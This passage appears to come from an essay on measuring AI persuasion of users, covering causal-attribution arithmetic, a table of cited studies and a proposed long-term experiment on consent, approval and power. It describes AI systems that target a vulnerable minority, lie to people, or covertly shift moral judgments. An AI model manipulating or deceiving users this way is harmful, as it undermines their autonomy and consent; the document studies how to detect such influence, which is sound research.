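An average of 1.9 points could mean that everyone moved by 1.9 points, or that 2% of people moved by 95 and the rest not at all. The second possibility is worth taking seriously, given the models that learned to target a vulnerable 2%. Researchers might notice a few very large shifts by looking at the full range of ratings, but they couldn't detect the AI that swapped the future cooks and teachers this way.

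Sometimes an experiment supports a strong conclusion about what caused one person's change. In *Just the Facts*, 23.1% of people who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after talking to the AI, compared with 1.5% in the control group. If we take these rates at face value, at most 1.5 of the 23.1 percentage points represent people who would have crossed the midpoint anyway. So for a randomly chosen person who crossed it after talking to the AI, the chance that the AI made the difference is at least (23.1 − 1.5) / 23.1, or about 94%.

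That answer depends on what the AI is compared with. In the policy experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, about 16.5 percentage points more than after talking to a human persuader. The same calculation gives a minimum chance of only about 34% (16.5 / 48) that someone who switched after talking to the AI would have stayed opposed after talking to a human instead. This is the relevant figure if a campaign would otherwise have sent a human persuader.

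An AI that showed her good evidence and an AI that lied to her could produce identical results in both groups, so neither percentage is the chance that she was manipulated. Someone has to read the conversation to tell the two cases apart.

Testing one person repeatedly, with the AI in some weeks and without it in others, does not work for measuring lasting influence. Whatever the AI changed in the first week is still there in the second, so a second week without the AI can't serve as a comparison. This design can work for mood, which returns to normal.

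### Testing consent, approval and power together

The comparisons in these studies bear on different criteria:

| Study | What it mainly measured | What its comparison could support |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, against expert persuaders | Attitudes and donations | An average baseline without persuasion, or with human persuasion |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, on political actions | Attitudes and actions | An average baseline |
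| *Just the Facts* | Beliefs | An average baseline |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments | Earlier against later judgments, with a neutral chatbot as baseline |
| *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | Mood and wellbeing | A baseline with a less friendly AI |
| Akbulut and colleagues, on personalised advice | Attitudes to advice, disclosure and regret | Later approval, and a baseline with a generic AI |
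| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of changed beliefs and actions | Immediate approval against regret |
| Williams and Carroll | A model's tactics with simulated users | The AI's incentive and aim |
| Akbulut and colleagues, on manipulation | Beliefs, actions and tactics | The AI's manner, and a baseline of one-sided reading |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | A model's replies to simulated users | The AI's manner |

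The last column doesn't include consent. Participants agreed to take part in the experiments, but that doesn't mean they agreed to have their minds changed in a particular way. Teng's volunteers didn't know that one of the chatbots was trying to alter their moral judgments. The table also has no measure of a person's power over a range of goals.

One study could test consent, later approval and power together:

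1. Before anyone meets the AI, the researchers record each participant's values and plans. They also ask which methods of influence she would accept, such as arguments, reminders or daily praise, and which results.
2. They assign people at random to a month with no AI, with an assistant that only carries out requests, or with an assistant that also uses a method they accepted.
3. A week after the month ends, and again after ten months, they give every group the same balanced facts and then measure values. Differences that survive the facts are less likely to be mere differences in belief.
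4. They ask each participant whether she approves of how she has changed, then show her a record of what the AI did and ask again.
5. They give each participant goals drawn at random from a list and pay her for reaching them, once with the AI and once without.

The people who had no AI can also help researchers judge approval. If they read anonymous records from the other groups, their average verdict estimates what the influenced people would have said if nobody had influenced them. If 90% of the people whom an assistant praised into a new habit approve of the records, but only 30% of the people who had no AI do, the praise has probably changed the standard people judge by. If the two groups agree, later approval deserves more trust.

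The last step tests power because the goals are random. People who chose their own goals might choose only those the AI had made easy. Heitzig and Potham's measure could turn the results into a score. Suppose there are four goals and *ζ* is 2. People who had the plain assistant reach each goal 90% of the time, which gives log₂(4 × 0.9²), or about 1.7 bits. People who had the praising assistant always reach the goal it praised but reach the others only 40% of the time, which gives log₂(1 + 3 × 0.4²), or about 0.6 bits, even though both groups might say they were equally satisfied.

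The study would have to be large. With 2,782 people, the ten-month estimate of the AI's effect on attitudes was uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, and halving that uncertainty would take roughly four times as many people. The study would also have to make its comparisons among people who accepted a method, giving it to some of them and not to others, because people who accept daily praise, for example, probably differ in other ways from people who refuse it.

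For the same reason, the study can't show what happens to people who refuse. No ethics board should let researchers condition people who have refused, so experiments can't create the clearest cases of manipulation. Researchers would have to look for those cases in ordinary use, by asking people for permission to link their conversations over time and interviewing them months later.
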